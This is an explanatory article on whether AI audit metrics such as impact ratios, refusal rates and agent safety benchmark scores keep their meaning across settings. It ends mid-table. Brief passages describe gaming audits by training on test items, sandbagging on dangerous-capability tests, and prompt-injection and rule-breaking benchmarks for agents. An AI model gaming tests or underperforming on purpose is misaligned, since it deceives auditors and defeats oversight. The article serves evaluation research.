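# Whether fixed AI audit metrics stay valid when reused in different settings

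## Audit metrics and what it means for one to be valid

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system against criteria that the auditor sets in advance. Companies, regulators and outside researchers use audits to find out such things as whether hiring software favours men over women, or whether a chatbot will help someone commit a crime. Many audits reuse the same measures. The auditor computes the same quantity for each product and compares it with the same cut-off, sometimes even when the law places the products in different risk tiers. Reuse makes audits cheaper and products easier to compare. But the products are used in settings that differ in task, users, population, language and surrounding software. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether a measure of an AI system still means the same thing when the setting changes.

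### Who audits, and how an audit reaches a verdict

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, define auditing as the systematic evaluation of an AI system, its development and its behaviour against predetermined criteria. They count pre-release risk assessments, ongoing monitoring and compliance tests as audits. The findings go to someone who can act on them, and *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023) lists the audited company, the public, regulators and parties to legal proceedings as recipients.

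A company can audit itself, hire an outside firm, or undergo an audit it didn't request. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, orders these arrangements by independence. Company staff have the best access and the least independence. Fully independent auditors choose their own questions and publish their findings, but often have much poorer access. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, would call a product team's check of its own work an evaluation, not an audit. For the most capable general-purpose systems, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes third-party audits with access to non-public information, but acknowledges that the field has no universally accepted criteria for such audits.

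A quantitative audit needs a metric, a test set and a pass mark. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests. The auditor writes a test set of 500 such requests, sends them to the chatbot and counts the refusals. The metric is the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that the chatbot refuses. If it refuses 480, its refusal rate is 480/500, or 0.96. The pass mark is the value that determines whether the audit accepts or flags a system. With a pass mark of 0.95, this chatbot passes.

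There are three reasons to doubt this verdict. If the 500 requests are a random sample from a larger set, sampling error alone gives a margin of about 0.017 either side of 0.96, so the true rate may well be below the pass mark. A chatbot that declined every request, including harmless ones, would score a perfect 1.0. And an auditor who chose the pass mark after seeing the result could produce either verdict, which is why Bogen wants evaluators to define the acceptable range before they run the test.

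### The fairness measures

Hiring audits mostly compare groups. The invented figures below describe 200 applicants for one job. We assume, unrealistically, that the auditor knows who could do the job.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 60 | 44 |
| Qualified and selected | 45 | 33 |
| Unqualified and selected | 5 | 7 |
| All selected | 50 | 40 |

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants that the tool selects, here 0.50 for men and 0.40 for women. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so for women it is 0.40/0.50, or 0.8. The final rule from New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP, 2023) bases bias audits under the city's hiring law on these selection rates.

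The best-known pass mark for the impact ratio is the four-fifths rule, from the employee selection guidelines that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission adopted with other federal agencies (EEOC, 1978). Enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio in the example is exactly 0.8, and would be 0.78 if one fewer woman were selected. The guidelines also include exceptions in both directions, which people often leave out when they cite the rule. A smaller gap may still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers. If a tool selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.6, but the gap is only two people. If it selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.82, but chance cannot plausibly explain the difference. The guidelines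 also allow some reuse of evidence. When an employer's own numbers are too small, agencies may consider evidence from elsewhere, provided that employers used the procedure "in the same manner in similar circumstances".

The rule's legal standing is now in doubt. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), the Justice Department office that advises the US government on law, concluded in June that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reported that the EEOC's agenda projected that a final rule rescinding the guidelines' interpretive parts would be issued in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027. The dispute concerns what employers are liable for, and auditors can still use the impact ratio.

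Demographic parity requires every group to have the same selection rate. In the example, the rates differ by ten percentage points. Equalised odds requires every group to have the same error rates, so the tool must select the same share of qualified people from each group, and likewise for unqualified people. It selects 45 of 60 qualified men and 33 of 44 qualified women (0.75 in both cases), and 5 of 40 unqualified men and 7 of 56 unqualified women (0.125 in both cases). The tool therefore satisfies equalised odds exactly but fails demographic parity.

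Calibration concerns what a predicted probability is worth. A tool is calibrated if, among the people to whom it gives a 90% chance of being qualified, 90% really are, in each group. Suppose the tool attaches that figure to everyone it selects. For men it is right, since 45 of the 50 are qualified. For women the share is 33 of 40, or 82.5%, so the tool overstates their chances. The discrepancy follows from arithmetic. Write *p* for the share of a group that is qualified. With the error rates above, the share of selected people who are qualified is

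0.75*p* / (0.75*p* + 0.125(1 − *p*)),

and this changes with *p*, which is 0.60 for the men and 0.44 for the women.

One set of 200 decisions therefore passes one fairness test and fails two others. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025) note in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* that many fairness metrics are incompatible in this way and that the right choice depends heavily on the context in which people use the model. An auditor who reuses a metric in a new setting also reuses the choice made for the earlier one, often without noticing.

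### Construct validity, external validity and measurement invariance

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, distinguish criteria from constructs. A criterion is something an auditor can observe directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular textbook. A construct is an abstract property, such as reasoning ability or trustworthiness, that an auditor can only infer. The impact ratio of 0.8 is a fact about 200 applicants, but the claim that the tool is fair needs much more support because fairness is a construct.

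Construct validity is the degree to which a metric measures the property that people say it measures. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that AI benchmarks (standard test sets with a scoring rule) measure abstract properties indirectly, and that no definite metric for those properties exists. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, the psychologist Samuel Messick (1995) described two ways a test can lack construct validity. The first is construct underrepresentation, where the test is too narrow. A refusal test made up entirely of blunt single questions has this fault if real misusers spread a dangerous request over a long conversation. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, where something other than the property affects the score. Truong and colleagues cite measures of toxic language that neglected dialect and flagged speech from minority groups about twice as often as other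 content, so the scores partly reflected how people talk.

Such problems seem to be common. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) credits Jacobs and Wallach with showing that fairness metrics routinely measure something other than their stated target. It also finds that construct validity still gets limited attention in AI evaluation.

External validity is the degree to which a result obtained in one setting holds in another. A metric can have good construct validity in its first setting and still lack external validity. An auditor might accurately measure a chatbot's refusals when testing the model on its own, yet learn little about how it refuses inside a product with its own instructions and tools. For that reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* asks auditors to verify that the system they evaluated matches the deployed one, including its configuration and context of use.

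Measurement invariance is a more exact condition: the same score must stand for the same amount of the property in every setting under comparison. *Position* (2025), which objects to giving AI models tests designed for humans, explains it with a model from psychological testing. In the usual notation, the score *x* on a test item is

*x* = *τ* + *λθ* + *ε*.

Here *θ* is the true amount of the property, *λ* (the loading) is how strongly the score responds to it, *τ* (the intercept) is the score when *θ* is zero, and *ε* is noise. Full invariance requires the loading, the intercept and the behaviour of the noise to be the same for every group or setting.

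A difference in intercepts can change whether a model meets a fixed pass mark, even when the model is equally safe in both settings. In a noise-free example, the equation describes a whole safety test in English and Portuguese, with a *θ* of 0.8 and a loading of 0.9 in both languages. If the intercept is 0.10 in English and 0 in Portuguese, the model scores 0.82 in English and 0.72 in Portuguese, so a pass mark of 0.80 accepts it in English and flags it in Portuguese. A second, less safe model with a *θ* of 0.7 scores 0.73 and 0.63, which is 0.09 below the first model in each language. Equal loadings, a weaker condition called metric invariance, are thus enough for comparing the two models within a language, but a fixed pass mark also needs equal intercepts because it depends on the level of the score.

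Psychologists have checked scales and surveys for invariance across languages for years, but *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found no earlier work that had done so systematically for AI benchmarks. AI benchmarks also face a technical obstacle that human tests don't. Language models read text in fragments called tokens, and the same content can break into very different numbers of tokens in different languages. *Lost in Translation* (2026) explains that bias scores that depend on the probability a model gives to a sentence are therefore not in the same units across languages.

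### Validity belongs to a use

Whether an audit metric such as the impact ratio or the refusal rate is valid depends on where it is used, if we follow the dominant view in educational testing, which debated the same question decades ago. On that view, validity belongs to the meaning of the scores. As Messick wrote, "Validity is not a property of the test or assessment as such". Scores depend on the people who respond and on the context as well as on the questions, so each move to another population or setting requires evidence that the scores still mean the same thing.

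Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) turned this into a procedure in which the tester writes out the chain of inferences from the answers to the decision, then checks each one. Kane also argues that ambitious claims need more support than modest ones, and that validating an interpretation of a score does not validate a use based on it. Both points are very important for audits. The testing profession's joint *Standards*, quoted in Shepard's *Evaluating test validity* (2016), likewise define validity by how well evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores "for proposed uses of tests".

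Salaudeen and colleagues apply the argument to AI. A high score on olympiad mathematics problems is reasonable evidence that a model can solve textbook linear algebra, but the same score is weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert. Similarly, they argue that an auditor can use a count of a model's harmful outputs on medical questions as a measure of safety in that domain, but a claim that the model is ready for deployment is valid only if the questions cover the range of possible harms and fit medical standards. The pass mark also needs its own justification. They observe that even a perfectly measured property can support an invalid claim if the threshold does not suit the context or the consequences of a mistake. For example, a refusal rate of 0.96 might be high enough for a puzzle game but far too low for a system that advises on poisons.

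Denny Borsboom and colleagues disputed this account in 2004, arguing that a test is valid if the property it is meant to measure exists and differences in that property cause differences in scores. This makes validity a feature of the test again. The two accounts also differ on the consequences of testing, which Messick counted as part of validity and Borsboom treats as a separate, ethical matter. The disagreement matters less for reuse, because a new language or population can break the causal link between property and score just as it can undermine an interpretation. An auditor who accepts either account therefore has to check validity again.

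### Two ways for a reused metric to fail

Nobody in the examples so far has tried to influence the result. According to Goodhart's law, once a measure becomes a target, people try to improve the measure itself, and it stops being a good guide to what it stood for. In an audit, gaming means raising the score without improving the property it is supposed to measure.

Suppose a firm installs the chatbot with the refusal rate of 0.96 in a Portuguese-language pharmacy service, where customers ask about drugs in ways that the test never covered. The chatbot declines a far smaller share of dangerous requests than it did in the audit, although the model is unchanged and its developer has never seen the test. Now suppose instead that the chatbot stays in its original setting, but the developer obtains the 500 test requests and trains the model to decline them. The rate rises to 0.99, but the model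 answers other dangerous requests as readily as before. In the equation, the new setting changes the intercept or the loading, whereas the training raises the score without changing *θ*.

Adaptation of this second kind can happen without bad faith. Messick observed that test-takers who are already familiar with the material get invalidly high scores, whether that familiarity is deliberate or inadvertent, and a model's training data can include test questions by accident. Adaptation can also lower scores. Where a high score on a test of dangerous abilities would trigger restrictions, the worry is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance.

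A gap between the audit score and later behaviour could come from either failure, and testing the chatbot on fresh requests helps to tell them apart. If it scores 0.99 on the old requests and 0.90 on new ones of the same kind in the original setting, familiarity with the test is the likely explanation. If it does equally well on old and new requests there, and its score drops only in the pharmacy, the change of setting caused the drop. Both failures can happen at once, particularly with a well-known metric that has already been used in many audits. The remedies also conflict, because publishing a test in full lets a hospital or an employer judge whether it suits their own setting but also gives the developer the questions.

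## Theory: when a fairness measure carries over to a new setting

We can state exactly what must stay the same between two settings for a fairness result from the first to hold in the second. These conditions differ between measures, so some results in an audit can carry over when others don't.

### What has to stay the same

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) lists conditions under which three fairness measures carry over to a new setting, drawing on proofs in *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2019). In the example of a tool that flags hospital patients for extra care, *Y* is the true outcome (sick or healthy), *A* is the patient's group, *V* is the information the tool uses, and *S* is the site. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent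 of", and the bar ∣ means "given". So *Y* ⊥ *S* ∣ *V* means that once you know *V*, the site gives no further information about *Y*.

| Measure | Unchanged if | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Classification error, given the inputs | *Y* ⊥ *S* ∣ *V* | Patients who look the same to the tool are equally likely to be sick at both sites |
| Demographic parity gap | *V* ⊥ *S* ∣ *A* | Each group has the same mix of inputs at both sites |
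| Equalised odds gap | *V* ⊥ *S* ∣ *Y*, *A* | Within each group, sick patients have the same mix of inputs at both sites, and so do healthy patients |

The demographic parity gap is the highest group's selection rate minus the lowest group's. The equalised odds gap is the same difference, calculated separately for sick and healthy patients. The first condition keeps the error rate constant only among patients with the same inputs, so the overall error rate can still rise if the second site has more patients who are hard to classify. The conditions for the two gaps are sufficient but not necessary, since a gap can also stay the same when two changes cancel out.

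### One tool at two sites

Suppose the tool flags 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy people in both groups at both sites, and only the share of people who are sick differs.

| | Site 1, group A | Site 1, group B | Site 2, group A | Site 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who are sick | 20% | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| Share whom the tool flags | 24% | 24% | 38% | 17% |
| Share of flagged people who are sick | 67% | 67% | 84% | 47% |

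If *p* is the share of a group that is sick, the tool flags 0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) of the group. At site 1 this is 0.24 for both groups, so the impact ratio is 1. At site 2 the ratio is 0.17/0.38, or about 0.45, far below the four-fifths pass mark. Equalised odds holds at both sites, because the tool always flags 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy people in each group. Demographic parity holds only at site 1, although the tool has not changed. A flag also means something different at site 2, where a flagged person in group A is much more likely to be sick than one in group B.

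Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that equalised odds always carries over if the only change is how common the disease is in each group. Demographic parity can hold both before and after such a change only if the tool is useless, flagging sick and healthy people equally often, or if the changes in the groups offset each other exactly. In the example, they offset only if disease rises or falls by the same number of percentage points in both groups. In their simulations, the equalised odds gap stayed near 0.03 while the demographic parity gap grew from almost zero to more than 0.2. But Asiaee and Aryan constructed the data to satisfy their assumption, so the simulations confirm the algebra and don't show how often real sites differ in this way. The assumption would fail if, say, patients at the second site came to hospital later and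 sicker, since the tool might then catch more than 80% of them.

The ratio of 0.45 does not necessarily mean the tool is faulty. Group A has four times as much disease as group B at site 2, so a tool that flagged both groups equally often would have to miss more sick people in A or flag more healthy people in B. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that equal performance across groups is an unreliable measure of fairness when the data accurately reflect populations with different health. This includes equalised odds, because even the best possible predictor will generally have different error rates in such groups. A gap at a new site is therefore a reason to examine the population before concluding that the tool is at fault.

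A screener's impact ratio can also stay the same while its error rates change. Suppose a second employer adopts the first employer's CV screener and attracts the same applicants, but needs different skills. The screener selects the same people, so its impact ratio is unchanged. But different people now count as qualified, and its error rates may have become much worse for one group than for the other. An auditor who computed only the impact ratio would miss this.

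### What happened with medical data

Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to recognise skin conditions on 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They measured accuracy as how often the right condition was among the model's top three predictions. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on the American test cases and 12.86 points on the Colombian ones.

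To find out why, they drew a diagram of which variables influence which, and tested whether the site directly affected each one. For example, they compared how common each medical condition was at the two sites after weighting the patients to match in age and sex. The site affected every variable. The Colombian patients were older, three of the 27 diagnostic categories differed in frequency even after the weighting, and the photographs differed even between patients with the same medical condition and demographics. None of the three conditions in the table above held.

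Their second case stayed within one hospital system. They trained a model on 80% of 17,641 general intensive care patients to predict who would stay more than three days, then tested it on held-out patients from the same units and on 10,442 patients in the cardiac units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both places. But the model served patients aged 45 to 64 worse than others in general intensive care and better than others in the cardiac units. Comparing only the size of the gap would therefore suggest successful transfer and miss the change in which group was at a disadvantage.

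When the researchers adjusted the model's predictions in general intensive care to satisfy equalised odds across age groups, the equalised odds gap there fell almost to zero. In the cardiac units, the same adjustment raised that gap from 0.05 to 0.16, and the accuracy gap between age groups grew to 11.4 points. A developer who tuned a product to pass an audit in general intensive care would have passed without cheating, but the product would have harmed cardiac patients.

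The researchers selected these two cases because fairness failed to transfer, so the cases can't show how common such failures are. Validation studies across many hospitals are better evidence for that. The diagnostic test can detect a difference between sites, but with small samples a result of "no difference" is weak evidence that the sites are alike.

Results from census data are similar to those from medicine. In *Context matters for fairness*, Ghodsi, Alani and Ntoutsi (2022) built a model for each US state and Puerto Rico to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied each model everywhere else. These models generally had larger gaps in error rates between racial groups than a model built on national data. The state models' largest gap was between white people and people who were neither white nor Black, while the national model's was between white and Black people.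 More varied training data seems to reduce the gaps, but it didn't remove them.

### How much worse can the gap get?

An auditor who can't show that the conditions hold may still be able to limit the damage. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, calculate the worst gap that a limited change in the population can produce. When only the amount of disease changes, and there are two groups, their result is

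new gap ≤ old gap + *B*<sub>A</sub>|*t*<sub>A</sub> − *f*<sub>A</sub>| + *B*<sub>B</sub>|*t*<sub>B</sub> − *f*<sub>B</sub>|.

The gap is the demographic parity gap, *t* is the share of sick people the tool flags, *f* is the share of healthy people it flags, and *B* is the largest change in the share of the group that is sick. For the two sites above, this gives 0 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.21, which equals the real gap, 0.38 − 0.17.

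The bound is exact here because disease rose in one group and fell in the other. If it had risen in both, to 40% in A and 30% in B, the bound would still be 0.21 but the real gap would be 0.07. The demographic parity gap can also grow more for a tool that better separates the sick from the healthy, because its *t* − *f* is larger.

Auditors can also use the formula to work backwards from the largest acceptable gap. If that gap is 0.07, the result from site 1 covers any new site where the changes in the two groups add up to no more than ten percentage points. This claim requires true outcomes from the first site, a credible limit on the change in each group, and good reason to think that sick people look the same to the tool at both sites, and that healthy people do too. The claim applies only to the difference between the groups' rates, since the same difference can occur with different ratios.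 In the example, a gap of 0.21 corresponds to an impact ratio of 0.45, but a tool that selected 90% of one group and 69% of the other would have the same gap and a ratio of 0.77.

A second bound covers the case where the mix of patients changes but similar patients remain equally likely to be sick:

new gap ≤ old gap + Σ √(*β*(1 − *β*) × Var(*ω*)).

The sum runs over the two groups, *β* is a group's selection rate at the first site, and *ω* is how common each kind of patient is at the new site relative to the old one. This bound can be very loose. If each group has a selection rate of 0.24 and a variance in *ω* of 0.25, so that a typical kind of patient becomes about 50% more or less common, the bound allows a gap of 0.43.

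Chen and colleagues compared both bounds with US census data. Within states, the main change between 2014 and 2018 was in the outcomes, and the first bound overestimated how much the gap grew but had the right order of magnitude. Between states, the main change was in the mix of people, and the second bound was useful only for some of the cut-offs they tried. Both kinds of change happened together in the Colombian skin data, and Chen and colleagues warn that an auditor can't simply add the two bounds in such cases.

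Newer work tries to avoid specifying the shift. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) defines fairness as stability when the groups' proportions change, and offers guarantees that don't require knowledge of the new population. In the two-site example, though, the change happened within the groups, so a guarantee about their proportions would not have helped.

Some decision rules work well in new settings. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) calibrated a rule for when to act on a fairness gap under one set of statistical conditions and tested it under five others. In four of them, including rare outcomes and noisy model behaviour, the rule's decision loss was within 2% of the lowest achievable. In the fifth, where bias was extremely rare, the loss was 54.5% above the lowest achievable because evidence accumulated so slowly that the rule delayed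 action.

### Does reweighting solve the problem?

An auditor can try to correct for the new population by reweighting data from the first site. If older patients are twice as common at the new site, the auditor counts each older patient from the first site twice and recomputes the metric. This requires data on the new patients' characteristics but not their outcomes. Singh and colleagues prove that a developer who reweights this way can find the best fair model for the new site if the conditions for error and for the chosen fairness measure both hold.

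The two-site example shows what can happen when they don't. For simplicity, suppose the auditor records only each patient's group and whether the tool flagged them. At site 1, two-thirds of flagged people and about 5% of the others are sick. Reweighting keeps those two figures and changes only the share of people flagged, to 38% of group A and 17% of group B. The auditor would then estimate that the tool catches 89% of sick people in A but only 72% in B, and that it wrongly flags 18% of healthy people in A and 7% in B. The true figures are 80% and 10% in both groups, so the tool satisfies equalised odds, but reweighting makes it appear to violate them.

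The auditor gets the right answer by assuming instead that the 80% and 10% carry over. Then 0.38 = 0.1 + 0.7*p* gives *p* = 0.40 for group A, and the same calculation gives 0.10 for group B. Asiaee and Aryan use more refined versions of this method to estimate disease rates without outcome data. Choosing the right correction therefore depends on knowing what stayed the same. Singh and colleagues point out that nobody can test these assumptions without outcomes from the new site, except for the condition for demographic parity. The auditor hardly needs the correction for demographic parity, since they can run the tool on the new patients and count the flags. An auditor who has collected enough outcomes to check the other assumptions can often compute the error rates directly.

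Even data on the new population's characteristics may be missing, and *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018) describes having such data as rare. Reweighting also works badly when the new site has many patients of a kind that was almost absent from the old site, because the result then depends on a handful of old cases. *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift* (2020) therefore uses a method that assumes the worst case consistent with the data, instead of relying on weights.

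Using a correction to repair the tool, rather than to measure it, can make other results worse. In a simulation by Asiaee and Aryan, new cut-offs for each group reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.106 to 0.020, but lowered accuracy by about two percentage points and raised the equalised odds gap from 0.029 to about 0.15. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, studied models trained to classify handwritten digits from images with misleading colours. Balancing the training data raised accuracy in the worst-off group from 38% to 84% when the colour had no connection with the shape of the digit, but when the digit helped to determine the colour, a model trained on balanced data had zero accuracy in that group.

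Reweighting is therefore a reasonable way to estimate a metric at a new site when there is independent evidence of how the sites differ, which reweighting itself can't provide.

### The portability trap

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes the "portability trap", in which a solution designed for one social context can mislead or do harm in another. A definition of fairness can be wrong in the new setting even if every statistic stays the same.

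Suppose an employer uses a tool to choose whom to interview. The tool correctly selects 80% of the people it should select in both groups, but wrongly selects 10% of group A and 20% of group B. It passes an audit that checks only whether qualified people have the same chance of selection in each group. That metric is defensible here because a wrong rejection ends someone's application, while a wrong selection only gives the employer an extra interview to do. Now suppose a court uses a tool with the same error rates to decide whom to detain before trial. A wrong selection now jails someone who would have done no harm, and this happens twice as often in group B. The tool would still pass the same audit, but the metric is wrong for this setting because it ignores wrong selections.

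Selbst and colleagues add that two courts may differ so much that a system does not transfer well between them. They also argue that statistical methods for adapting a model to a new site represent context only as a change in the distribution of features and outcomes, which leaves out most of what makes a decision fair or unfair. The proof about reweighting illustrates their point, because Singh and colleagues assume that the same fairness constraint is appropriate at both sites.

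The context also includes procedures and people. In US employment law, as Selbst and colleagues explain, an impact ratio below 0.8 is only the first step. The employer can then argue that the test is job-related and necessary, and the other side can propose a less discriminatory alternative. An auditor who applies the 0.8 threshold to a hospital tool leaves out these later steps, which gave the threshold its meaning. A fairness guarantee about a risk score for defendants may also fail if judges follow the score only some of the time, or ignore it more often for one group.

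Taken to its extreme, this argument would rule out every shared metric, since all metrics leave something out. de Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025), in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, offer a more workable version, in which any large organisation has to simplify and the harm comes from leaving out context that matters. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) suggests deciding what matters by starting from a conception of fairness, such as John Rawls's theory of justice, and deriving a metric from it for a particular context, such as a bank. An auditor who works this way reuses the argument in each new setting, but the metric may change. For example, the same concern for those with most to lose could support comparing wrongful rejections when auditing hiring, and wrongful detentions when auditing courts.

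## Reviews and experiments: one safety score under different conditions

A chatbot's safety score can change with the requests in the test, the language, the software around the model, and the person or program that judges the answers. Several experiments vary one of these conditions and measure how much the score changes. Reviews of existing tests help explain why the changes can be so large.

### What safety tests measure

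*Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviews 445 language-model benchmarks. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall et al., 2026) cites the review's main figures: 47.8% of the benchmarks measure something whose definition is contested, 38.2% reuse data from earlier benchmarks, and only 16.0% report any statistical test. Readers therefore often can't tell whether chance could explain a three-point difference between two settings.

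Safety benchmarks also cover a narrow range of risks. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, sorted 210 benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only risks their designers defined in advance, for example with a fixed list of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Another 33 search for new versions of known risks, and two look for risks that nobody had anticipated. Only five test well-documented weaknesses of machine learning, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data, which an auditor needs to know about to reuse a score elsewhere. In 143 of the benchmarks, the model answers isolated messages. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and treat their counts as rough trends.

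Metrics with the same name can also measure different things. In *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), Solanke catalogued 195 safety benchmarks and how each calculates its metrics. One "safety score" counts how often a model withholds forbidden information, another is an equally weighted average of several aspects of safety for a particular user, and a third is a weighted score for medical safety. Some refusal metrics reward a model for declining harmful requests, while others penalise it for declining harmless ones. Solanke gives examples of such clashes but did not count them.

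The label "F1" has the same problem. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged items that are truly harmful) with recall (the share of harmful items that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Solanke found benchmarks that apply F1 to different units, such as whole prompts or single factual claims, and with different numbers of categories. Even when F1 is defined the same way, it changes with the setting because precision depends on how common harmful items are, as with the hospital tool at two sites. A detector that flags 80% of harmful messages and 10% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.84 if half of all messages are harmful, but 0.59 if one in ten is.

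### From a refusal rate to real exposure

A refusal rate doesn't change in this way, because it counts only harmful requests. But it also leaves out how often people make those requests. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries that are of this kind.

The query shares come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with ChatGPT. Sexual content makes up 5.93% of queries there, and violence and extremism 0.79%. Suppose a model has a refusal rate of 0.9 for both. In a million queries, it would answer 0.1 × 59,300 = 5,930 requests for sexual content and 0.1 × 7,900 = 790 for violent or extremist content. Exposure is therefore about 7.5 times as high for sexual content, despite the identical scores.

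The same calculation with actual refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, gives these results:

| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of queries | Answered per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.79% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 5.93% | 9,010 |

Haiku declines requests for sexual content more reliably than violent ones, yet would answer about six times as many of them. (Yu and colleagues print different results for the last two rows, equivalent to 11,500 and 1,200, but these don't follow from their formula.)

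An auditor can also calculate the minimum acceptable refusal rate. If a service can tolerate at most one such answer per 1,000 queries, the refusal rate must be at least 1 − 0.001/0.0593 = 0.983 for sexual content, but only 1 − 0.001/0.0079 = 0.873 for violence and extremism. If violent requests were ten times as common, the minimum for violence and extremism would rise to 0.987. A model with a refusal rate of 0.9 for that category would then fall well short of the minimum, although it would be good enough in the original setting.

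This calculation assumes that the test requests are about as hard to recognise as real ones. It also depends on WildChat, whose users may differ from those of any particular product. Exposure differs from harm, since one answer that helps an extremist could do more harm than thousands of sexual stories.

To include severity, Yu and colleagues roughly estimated the legal costs of copyright violations. In a copyright test, 0.6% of jailbreak attempts on GPT-4 Turbo succeeded. For a service with 3.65 million queries a year, they assume that 1% of queries are relevant jailbreak attempts, that 0.2% of successful attempts lead to legal costs, and that a typical award is $31,591. This gives about $14,000 a year, which they round to the nearest power of ten, $10,000. At the same failure rate, a service with a thousand times as many queries would face a thousand times the cost. The 1% is the weakest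 assumption, because it counts jailbreak attempts on any subject, not just copyright.

The number of users can matter as much as the kind of request. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave answers below a "good" standard 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts. But Yu and colleagues estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times greater, mainly because they assumed it had 59% of the use and Claude had 3%. They estimated exposure and did not observe actual harm.

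### Do different tests agree on which model is safest?

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, examined whether a model that does well on one safety test usually does well on others. They ran twelve models on four benchmarks for agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending emails. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks on request. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal rules to meet a performance target. Each model was tested on 50 tasks from AgentHarm, 50 from InjecAgent, up to 250 from AgentDojo and up to 80 from ODCV-Bench. The table gives the share of unsafe results for four of the models.

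| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Grok looks like the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the safest on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues measured overall agreement among the rankings with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when they show no agreement. They found a *W* of 0.10 (p = 0.94), which is no sign of agreement, since four unrelated rankings would produce about 0.25 on average. But with only eleven complete sets of results, the study could easily have missed a modest amount of agreement.

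Some disagreement between the tests is reasonable because they cover different risks. A model can refuse every harmful request from a user and still obey an instruction hidden in an email, so a pass on AgentHarm is poor evidence that the model resists prompt injection.

The disagreement between AgentDojo and InjecAgent is harder to explain, since both test injection. One reason is saturation, which means most systems score so well that a test no longer tells them apart. Ten of the twelve models scored 0.00 on InjecAgent, so it can hardly rank them. But saturation doesn't explain why GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 fell for no attacks on one test and every attack on the other.

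Li and colleagues argue that capable agents follow all instructions, including an attacker's, and that the AgentDojo results are genuine because models ranked similarly in four of its five simulated workplaces. But that consistency doesn't rule out a scoring error. Li and colleagues calculated attack success as one minus AgentDojo's "security" value. If that value recorded successful attacks rather than successful defences, the scores would be inverted in every workplace, and the models with an attack success of 1.00 would be the safest. The rank correlation of −0.53 between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, the strongest disagreement between any two tests, would then become positive. Someone should check what the value records before relying on the reversals.

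### The software around the model

Most published safety scores describe a bare model that receives a question and returns an answer. Products often add a scaffold, which is software that splits up tasks, adds instructions or calls tools. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested how much this matters with six models and 60,112 scored answers. The four benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models answered largely the same questions directly and through three scaffolds:

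- ReAct lets the model reason, use a simple tool such as a calculator, and look at the result before it continues.
- The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticise the first answer, which the first copy can then revise.
- Map-reduce splits the question into parts, has the model answer each part separately, and combines the results.

| Condition | Safe answers | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
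|---|---|---|
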